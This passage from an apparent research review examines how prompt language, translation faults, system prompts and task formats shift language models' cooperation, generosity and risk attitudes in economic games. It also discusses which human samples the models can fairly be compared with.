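| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

Translating the prompt can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the scenario was in English both times. But the instruction about reasoning had a large effect of its own, since the launch rate in English was only 40% without it. The experiment also doesn't show that the model reasoned like Japanese people, which would require knowing what they would decide in the same scenario.

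Comparison with human data matters because a model's answers can vary with the prompt language without preserving the differences between countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found this when they compared a model's simulated moral judgements in several languages with national surveys of values. The answers matched WEIRD countries best. The newest models haven't had even this kind of test for risk and delay. He et al. (2026) used newer models in their experiment on the price of an hour, but they changed only the user's country, not the prompt language.

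## Prompt language and choices toward other people

The prompt language also affects how often models cooperate and how much they offer, and researchers have tested this in models from 2026. As with risk and delay, such an effect suggests that a model has picked up the habits of a language's speakers only if it matches real differences between speakers of different languages. So far, which language makes a model more cooperative differs between models.

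### A prisoner's dilemma in five languages

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They collected the data in August and early September 2026. Each model played against a copy of itself for ten rounds, and both players knew the number of rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to keep its total penalty low:

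| Your choice | The other player picks A | The other player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 for you, 6 for the other | 0 for you, 10 for the other |
| B | 10 for you, 0 for the other | 2 for you, 2 for the other |

Picking A is defecting, and picking B is cooperating.

Han and colleagues also multiplied every penalty by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, so the penalty when both players picked A ranged from 0.06 to 6,000. This scaling doesn't change which choice is better, so a player who cares only about penalties should cooperate equally often at every scale. Each player read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", so the results don't show how the models choose by default. There were 40 games for each combination of model, language and scale, or 10,000 in all.

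The table gives the share of decisions in which each model cooperated, averaged over the ten scales.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 43% | 24% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 66% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 37% | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 80% | 84% | 60% | 59% |
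| Average | 62% | 60% | 57% | 58% | 55% |

The averages in the last row are close together because the models' differences cancel out. Vietnamese had the lowest cooperation rate for Claude and the highest for Grok, while Arabic had the lowest for GPT and the highest for Gemini. Language alone explained 1.5% of the variation between conditions, while language effects that differed from model to model explained 17%.

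Which prompt language produces more cooperation can also depend on the size of the penalties. With the smallest penalties, GPT cooperated 75% of the time in French and 45% in English. With penalties a hundred times larger, it cooperated 55% of the time in French and 86% in English.

Changing the prompt language moved cooperation about as much as changing the scale, which alters the units but leaves the game the same. For a typical model, cooperation differed by about 23 percentage points between its most and least cooperative languages and by about 25 between its most and least cooperative scales, though ten scales give more room for an extreme value than five languages do.

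### How a translation can change the game

The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the numbers as penalties but asked the player to maximize its reward. Han and colleagues kept this fault so that their prompts would match those of *FAIRGAME* (2025), an earlier framework for testing models in games.

A model that followed the goal sentence and treated the numbers as rewards would face a prisoner's dilemma with the labels swapped. It would earn a higher reward from option B whatever the other player did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players would do better if they both picked A than if they both picked B. Han and colleagues would therefore record a selfish player's choice of B as cooperation.

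If a model misread the game this way some of the time, its recorded cooperation rate would fall if it was usually high and rise if it was usually low. Three of the five models roughly fit this pattern. GPT and Grok, which mostly cooperated in the other three languages, had their lowest rates in Chinese and Arabic, and Claude, which mostly defected in the other three, had its highest rate in Chinese. Gemini doesn't fit, because its rate was already high and rose further in Arabic. The fault could therefore explain some of the differences, but we can't tell from the published rates how many.

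Han and colleagues treat the five prompts as five different stimuli rather than one prompt in five languages, and they say that their results don't identify a cultural mechanism. That seems right, and it would be right even if the goal sentence were consistent in all five languages. It is consistent in three, including English and Vietnamese, and the difference between those two still varied by model. Compared with English prompts, Vietnamese prompts lowered cooperation by roughly 20 points for Claude and GPT, raised it by about 10 for Grok and 5 for Gemini, and hardly changed it for Qwen.

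The models' rates were further apart in Vietnamese, where they ran from 24% to 84%, than in English, where they ran from 41% to 80%. A shared Vietnamese habit could raise some models' rates and lower others', since the models start from different places, but it should then bring the rates closer together. Only Chinese prompts brought them closer together than English ones did, and that would also happen if the models misread the game about half the time.

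*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports a similar difference between older models. Letting the players exchange messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic but made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in English, Arabic and Vietnamese.

A translation can also change the game without containing an obvious mistake. Qwen cooperated in 7% of its decisions when told it was cooperative and in 80% when told it was selfish, and Grok showed a smaller reversal of the same kind. Han and colleagues think the story probably caused this, because a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogators. Chinese has two common words for cooperating, *hezuo* for working together and *peihe* for going along with what someone asks, which is what people often do with the police. The translator's choice between them could change a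 model's decisions.

People are also sensitive to word choice. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) describes six versions of a dictator game, all in the same language, that differed only in the verb for the available actions. The rate of altruistic choices was 5% with "boost" and 29% with "steal", so a 24-point gap between two languages could come from the choice of a single verb.

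### Separating the language from the translation

Back-translation would have caught the faulty goal sentence, which told the model to maximize a reward next to a list of penalties. In back-translation, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates the Chinese prompt into English, and the researcher compares the two English versions. The method is worse at catching differences in tone, since *hezuo* and *peihe* could both be translated as "cooperate".

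*Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) used GPT-4 to rate how positive or negative each possible action sounds in the instructions of past dictator experiments. Researchers could use the same kind of rating to detect a translation that makes selfishness sound worse than the original does, provided that the language itself doesn't affect GPT-4's ratings.

Using several translations per language would check the effect of tone more directly. Suppose three English wordings produce cooperation rates of 58%, 64% and 71%, and three Vietnamese translations produce 49%, 60% and 66%. The averages differ by six points, but the rates span 13 points within English and 17 within Vietnamese, so the six-point difference is not evidence of a language effect. The study by Han and colleagues used one prompt per language, which makes this comparison impossible. Variation between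 wordings is likely to be large. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) found that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task, had a significant effect on the model's choices in the dictator game.

The experiments in *The Language of Bargaining* come closest to passing such a check. Four older models accepted 93% of ultimatum proposals in English but 84% to 88% in Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi, and opening offers averaged 38 out of 100 in Punjabi and 43 to 45 in the other languages. Punjabi offers were still the lowest when the researchers reworded the instruction that set the language, including in one version written in the target language.

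The rules of that game were in English throughout, so a mistranslated payoff can't explain the result. But the experiment therefore changed the language the models bargained in more than the language of the prompt. The line "You speak and bargain only in Punjabi" may also have partly given the models a persona, because it describes a kind of person as well as a language.

A neutral control task would test whether a model interprets the payoffs the same way in each language. For example, the researcher could keep the penalty table but let a coin flip, instead of another player, decide the column. Nobody else would gain or lose, so a model that understood the table should pick A in every language. If it picked B more often in Chinese, a similar gap in the real game would not be evidence of a difference in cooperation. Han and colleagues confirmed that the recorded penalties matched the players'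 choices, but point out that this check doesn't test whether the models understood the dilemma.

### A public goods game in English and Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and a version of ChatGPT in a public goods game played by three copies of the same model. In each of ten rounds, each player either put 10 into the common pot or kept it. The experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing it among the players.

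In both languages, players contributed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases at the start, and more often when the factor was higher. Contributions tended to start higher and decline gradually in English, while in Vietnamese they often fell steeply within the first three rounds and ended lower.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, the prompts described the players as cooperative or selfish. Selfish players contributed almost nothing in either language (about 2% for Claude, 1% for Mistral and 0% for GPT-4o), so the gap between languages comes from the cooperative players. It was widest for GPT-4o, and the largest gap in the study was 29 points. Mistral contributed almost equally in both languages, although the paper's conclusion is that English produced substantially more cooperation in all three models.

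The study was designed to have ten runs per condition, but the curves for each round average ten runs for Mistral, eight for Claude and six for ChatGPT. Six runs contain 18 players. If about half of them contribute and all choose independently, the difference between two languages in a single round has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points, compared with about 25 for ten runs.

Those figures apply only to the first round. After that, the players see one another's choices and tend to change their own in the same direction. If all three members of a group always made the same choice, six runs would amount to six observations, and the margin would be about 57 points. Averaging over rounds and factors reduces the noise, so a gap that appears in most conditions is stronger evidence than a gap in one round. But the 29-point gap seems to come from GPT-4o, which probably had the fewest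 runs, and the largest of several noisy gaps is usually an overestimate.

Even if the gap is real, the steeper fall in Vietnamese could simply mean that the models followed their instructions more closely. The English prompt tells each player to "maximize your personal payoff", and keeping the money does that. Perhaps the Vietnamese translation states this more bluntly, but the appendix section on prompts gives only the English wording, so readers can't check.

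Huynh and colleagues also sorted models' play in the prisoner's dilemma by strategy and interpreted the differences between languages as "Linguistic-Cultural Priming". In the main text, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts lead to the most unconditional defection, which they think may reflect cultural patterns in the training data. In the appendix, English prompts lead to the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese prompts to the most unconditional cooperation. They link this to individualistic English writing and community-minded Vietnamese norms. Because they use culture to explain opposite results for Vietnamese, neither result supports a cultural explanation. The games also ran on FAIRGAME, so the Arabic prompts probably contained the faulty goal sentence. Several of the same researchers worked on the 2026 study, which avoids cultural explanations.

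### Comparisons with people who speak the language

No published study of the dictator, ultimatum or trust game seems to have compared a model's choices in several prompt languages with those of people who speak each language. Huynh and colleagues list the lack of matching human experiments as a limitation, and *The Language of Bargaining* had no human participants either. The simulated Global Preference Survey compared answers about trust with those of real respondents, but a script error spoiled its comparison of local languages with English.

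The best-known claim that prompt language brings out a culture is based on tests of social orientation and thinking style rather than choices in games. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found that GPT gave more group-oriented and context-sensitive answers in Chinese than in English. Psychologists report differences in the same direction between people in China and the United States. The study ran each test 100 times per language, using versions of GPT-4 and of ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

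Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models with more questions and found little effect of language overall. The original test items weren't available, so they wrote their own. In one of their four main experiments, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that Lu and colleagues had found a similar line made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction would hide any language effect. The other three experiments don't have this problem, so the effect is probably weaker or less general than the first study suggested.

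Much of the human data needed for a proper test with games already exists. MobLab has records of students in China and the United States playing the prisoner's dilemma and sharing games, and the Global Preference Survey has scores for altruism and trust. A researcher could give models the same tasks in each language and check, for example, whether the difference between their Chinese and English answers has the same direction and roughly the same size as the difference between Chinese and American players. In repeated games, first-round choices would give the fairest comparison, because later choices also depend on the partner, and a model playing a copy of itself has an unusual partner.

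Such a test would need more languages than these studies used, because with five languages the correlation between models' and speakers' average choices would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Researchers would also have to decide whose choices count as those of Arabic or English speakers, since both languages are spoken in many countries with different habits. Vietnamese would be a good first choice, because most of its speakers live in Vietnam, which the Global Preference Survey covered.

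## How the measure and the human sample change the answer

People who share a language, or even a country, choose differently, so it is hard to decide whose choices should represent English speakers. The population that a study finds closest to a model therefore depends partly on who took the human version of the test. It also depends on how the researchers posed the question and perhaps on what the model has already read about the experiment, and these factors alone can lead careful studies to disagree.

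### Students, villagers and national samples

In the dictator game, students at Emory University gave 32% on average, while people in rural Missouri gave 47%. A model that gives 45% would look unlike Americans if compared with the Emory students, but very like them if compared with the rural Missourians. Kenya has a similar gap in the ultimatum game, where the Gusii offered 40% and the Maragoli 25%.

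In Erdem and Ashok's study, the models grouped with Tanzania, but "Tanzania" could mean at least three populations: INTRA's mostly student respondents, the national sample of the Global Preference Survey (GPS), or the Hadza foragers in Henrich and colleagues' games. Resembling one of these groups is weak evidence of resembling the other two.

Comparisons of whole countries are more reliable if the samples are representative. In *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026) compared the large international datasets and found broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between measurement methods. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a research blog's summary, country rankings are remarkably stable within representative samples. The economists also merged existing datasets into one covering 116 countries, 40 more than the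 GPS.

A representative sample doesn't help if the question measures something other than patience. Falk and colleagues compared the GPS with older surveys that researchers sometimes use as substitutes. The World Values Survey asks whether children should learn thrift, and across 60 countries the answers had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with GPS patience. The psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of long-term orientation, based mainly on IBM employees, had a higher correlation of 0.44. But Eastern Europeans and Asians score as considerably more patient on Hofstede's index than in the GPS. A very patient model would therefore look Western on the GPS and could look East Asian on Hofstede's index.

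Within a country, richer people tend to take more risks, but people in richer countries are often less willing to take risks on average. A model that learned from well-off people in rich countries could therefore make riskier or more cautious choices than the world average. This makes its risk-taking weak evidence of whether its choices resemble those of Westerners, unless the researcher also compares it with people of different incomes.

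### Variation within and between countries

Differences between countries account for only a small part of the variation in the GPS: 13.5% for patience, 12.3% for altruism, 12.0% for positive reciprocity, 9.0% for risk taking, 8.2% for trust and 7.0% for negative reciprocity. The rest comes from differences among people in the same country and from measurement error.

Country averages are therefore close together. A 9.0% share means that the country averages for risk taking have a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 1 among individuals. If the averages follow a bell curve, a new wording that moved a model by 0.3 from the middle would carry it past about 26 of the 76 countries. A small change in the prompt can easily change the result of a study that reports only the nearest country.

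Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve this problem, because with about 1,000 people sampled in a typical country, even small differences are detectable. In risk taking, 78% of country pairs differ significantly. A significant difference between a model and a country may be no larger than the difference between two neighbouring countries.

An average can also hide a poor match. Suppose people in two countries and a model each divide $100 as dictators:

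| | Give $0 | Give $20 | Give $30 | Give $50 | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | $30 |
| Country B | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | $17.50 |
| Model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | $30 |

The model matches country A's average exactly, but nobody in either country gives $30. The Wasserstein distance, which compares whole sets of gifts, instead puts the two countries closer to each other than the model is to either. It is $12.50 between the two countries, $20 between the model and country A, and $22.50 between the model and country B.

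### Twelve models choosing investments

The prompt can also change which preference a model seems to have. The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested in June 2026 had to pick one of two investments by naming a letter, without reasoning first. Each investment had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and Buchanan and Foster estimated how much each model disliked risk with the formula

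V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here β measures risk aversion, not present bias or inequality. When β is zero, only the expected return affects the choice. All twelve models were risk averse, with estimates from 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral.

For example, at a β of 0.003, an investment that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% is worth 7.0, and a safer one that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10% is worth 5.6. At 0.009, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, they are worth 1.0 and 4.8, so the safer one is better.

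When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, the seven open models favoured it in all 1,260 comparisons, whichever letter it carried. But when one had the higher return and the other the lower risk, the models picked the same letter in 14% of cases after Buchanan and Foster swapped the two investments, so position decided those choices. That share rose to 42% when the two investments were about equally good by the formula.

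Buchanan and Foster also added a third investment, C, that was worse than the other two, A and B. If a model favours A over B by three to one, adding C shouldn't change those odds. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4, a Google model, and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding C changed how strongly the models preferred A to B, even though they rarely contradicted themselves about which investments were better.

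The layout mattered most for some of the smaller models. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the full sentences with a compact list, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is close to risk neutral. In the example above, the model would then favour the riskier investment. Its preference was weak with either layout, since the original estimates imply that it would choose the safer investment only about 54% of the time. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.011 to 0.004, while Gemma 4's barely changed.

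Training can also shift these preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B separately towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On investments that were not in the training data, the new versions had values of 0.00009 and 0.0046. A model's default attitude to risk may therefore depend more on a developer's choices late in training than on the people who wrote its training text. The experiment doesn't show which population the twelve models resemble, because no people took the test.

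### The system prompt in the dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues found a similar problem with generosity. They tested eight models from 2023 to 2025 on the dictator game, using ten neutral wordings and eight system prompts. One system prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant," and four were long ones associated with the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

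The short prompts changed little, except for Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on the last three. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. (The paper also lists Llama among the models that hardly responded to system prompts, so its result is unclear.)

A model's default choices therefore depend on which system prompt is treated as the default. Researchers usually use a model through a programming interface with a short system prompt or none, while people who use a chatbot get the company's long one. This may be why the web version of ChatGPT invested less than half as much as GPT-4 in Mei and colleagues' trust game.

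In the dictator game, most of the models usually split the money evenly under every system prompt, whereas people gave about 28% on average in a review of dictator experiments. When the models didn't split the money evenly, they mostly gave more than half. So the system prompt can change how far a model is from people, but it rarely brings the model closer to them.

### Why some tests find risk neutrality and others risk aversion

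Findings on risk conflict partly because the studies used different formats. Three studies that tested GPT-4o seem to disagree. When Erdem and Ashok asked for the most it would pay for each lottery, it bid exactly the expected value on at least half of them. When Song and colleagues had it choose between lotteries as a resident of Hong Kong, it was extremely cautious. When Buchanan and Foster asked it to pick an investment, it was risk averse.

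Each of these answers could come from a different rule. When asked for a price, a model may calculate it by multiplying. When asked about investments, it may follow the textbook advice to weigh return against variability, which would make it look risk averse. Song and colleagues told the model to answer as a particular person, which may lead it to draw on training text about how cautious people are.

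The age of the model matters as well. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, gave successive OpenAI models the same choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10. They looked for the sure amount that each model found as good as the gamble:

| Model | Sure amount as good as the gamble | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
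| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 | 0.07 |

The last column uses the formula for constant relative risk aversion. The models could reason only in their visible answers, so hidden reasoning doesn't explain the trend. GPT-4.1 was clearly risk-averse here, but it was one of the models that bid the expected value for Erdem and Ashok.

The figure for GPT-5.6 probably reflects how it breaks ties. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, but a sure 10 over the gamble, has a switching point of 9.5. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), GPT-4o and o3 chose the risk-free option every time the expected values were equal, and o3's response described this as a natural way to break the tie.

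Breaking ties in favor of the sure amount hardly matters when the amounts on the list are one token apart. But suppose the list offered only 5, 10 and 15 tokens. A model that cared only about expected value and broke ties this way would choose the gamble over a sure 5 tokens, but a sure 10 over the gamble. The midpoint would be 7.5, so by that measure the model would look as risk averse as GPT-4.1.

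Not all newer models are neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than competing models and responded more to the subject of the choice, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also less stable. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, while the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't move. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but higher numbers in its table mean less stability.) GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored the subject and treated each choice as a numerical bet. So for some newer models, the subject of a question may matter less than it seems to have mattered for GPT-4o.

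Training in mathematics seems to push models towards maximizing expected value. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical player who maximizes expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1 and other conversational models. Pairs of open models that differ mainly in mathematical training showed the same contrast. Asking a model to explain itself isn't enough to produce this shift, however. When Buchanan and Foster tried it with four small models, all four stayed risk averse, though two became less so and two more so.

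The 360 Americans who took the same test did not closely resemble either kind of model. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched them best, with a correlation of 0.42. But the test used only three pairs of lotteries, and the researchers think these brought out people's departures from expected value unusually strongly. A different set could have made people and models look more alike.

The format also affected people and models in opposite ways. When the researchers replaced stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes, the models' choices became more human-like, while people moved closer to expected value. A study that gave stated probabilities to one group and past outcomes to the other would therefore measure the effect of format as well as the difference between people and models.

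Even the ranking of models from bold to cautious may differ between tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared rankings on three tasks. The rankings on two tasks were identical, but their correlation with the third was only 0.33. The reported significance levels imply a sample of six models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

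### Answers that models may have read

The classic games appear in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of papers, so a model that switches in row 7 of Holt and Laury's lottery list may be risk-averse, or it may be reproducing a pattern from its training text, that people often switch around that row.

Changing the prizes would help separate the two. Suppose the higher prize in Option B is $9.00 instead of $3.85 and everything else stays the same. A risk-neutral chooser should switch in row 2 rather than row 5, and someone with an r of 0.5 should switch in row 4 rather than row 7. A model that still switches in row 7 has probably recalled the published pattern, because no single value of r fits both of its answers.

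Changing the amounts in a game can't reveal whether a model has learned a general rule such as "split evenly", because the rule works with any amount. Einwiller and colleagues varied the sum in the dictator game, sometimes to 20 decimal places, and replaced the money with litres of water or kilograms of rice. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from an even split. They can't have been repeating an answer about $10, but they may have been applying a rule they had read.

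A game in which familiar rules conflict would be more revealing. Suppose a dictator divides ten tokens, each worth $1 to her and $3 to the other player:

| What the dictator wants | Tokens given | Dictator gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most money for herself | 0 | $10 | $0 |
| Equal money | 2.5 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Equal tokens | 5 | $5 | $15 |
| The largest total | 10 | $0 | $30 |

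In the ordinary game, splitting the tokens equally also splits the money equally. By varying what the tokens are worth, a researcher can see whether a model's choices consistently fit one aim or just halve the number of tokens. People have played games of this kind, so the model's choices could also be compared with theirs.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared standard tasks with games whose details a model could not have memorized. They gave three open models 15 sets of choices that measure preferences, ten of them already established with people. The models then played three kinds of social dilemma, with 500 randomly generated scenarios for each. The scenarios differed in the number of rounds, the payoffs and the partner's strategy, which the prompt disclosed.

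Preferences estimated from the standard choices did not consistently predict what the models did in the dilemmas. Estimates from one dilemma helped somewhat to predict behavior in the others. The models may have given familiar answers to the standard choices because they had seen similar tasks before, but the dilemmas also required planning over several rounds, which could also explain the difference. Either way, a model that matches Danes or Peruvians on a standard questionnaire might not match them in an unfamiliar game.

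### A study that could separate the three positions

A study could show whether models choose like a Western population, the worldwide average or no human population only if it gave people and models the same tasks, in the same languages and for the same hypothetical payoffs. The nearest existing study is the simulated GPS in *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, but every prompt described a person, so it didn't measure the models' default choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* varied the order, framing and format for both people and models, but all its human participants lived in the United States. A decisive study would combine the first study's coverage with the second's matched variations, and leave out the personas.

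Each task would need several wordings, perhaps ten, the number Einwiller and colleagues used. Each human participant would see one at random, and each model would answer all of them. If a model's nearest country changes between wordings, the researchers shouldn't name a country. Back-translation and a neutral control task would guard against translation faults. Some of the tasks should be new, or have altered payoffs, so that recall alone can't produce a match.

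The researchers would then compare whole distributions rather than averages. Repeated answers from one model vary the way one person's answers do, so some of the people should answer twice. With those repeat answers, the researchers could test separately whether the model's usual choices are those of a plausible individual in a given country and whether its answers could substitute for a sample of that country's people.

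Finally, the researchers would have to say in advance how close two populations must be to count as alike. One reasonable margin is the typical distance between two Western European countries. Suppose that margin is 0.2 standard deviations and a model differs from a country by 0.05. If the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, it lies within the margin, so the two count as alike. If a smaller study finds the same difference with an interval from −0.35 to 0.45, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval extends beyond the margin, so the study hasn't shown that the two are alike.

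With such a margin, the three positions lead to different predictions. If models resemble Western populations, they should fall within the margin of most Western countries and outside it for most others. If they resemble a worldwide average, they should fall within the margin of a pool that weights each country by its population, and be no closer to Western countries than to the rest. If they resemble no population, they should fall outside the margin of the pool and of every country. A task can't separate the first two positions if the human populations fall within the margin of one another on it. Tasks that measure patience or the refusal of very large offers are better choices, because societies are known to differ on both.
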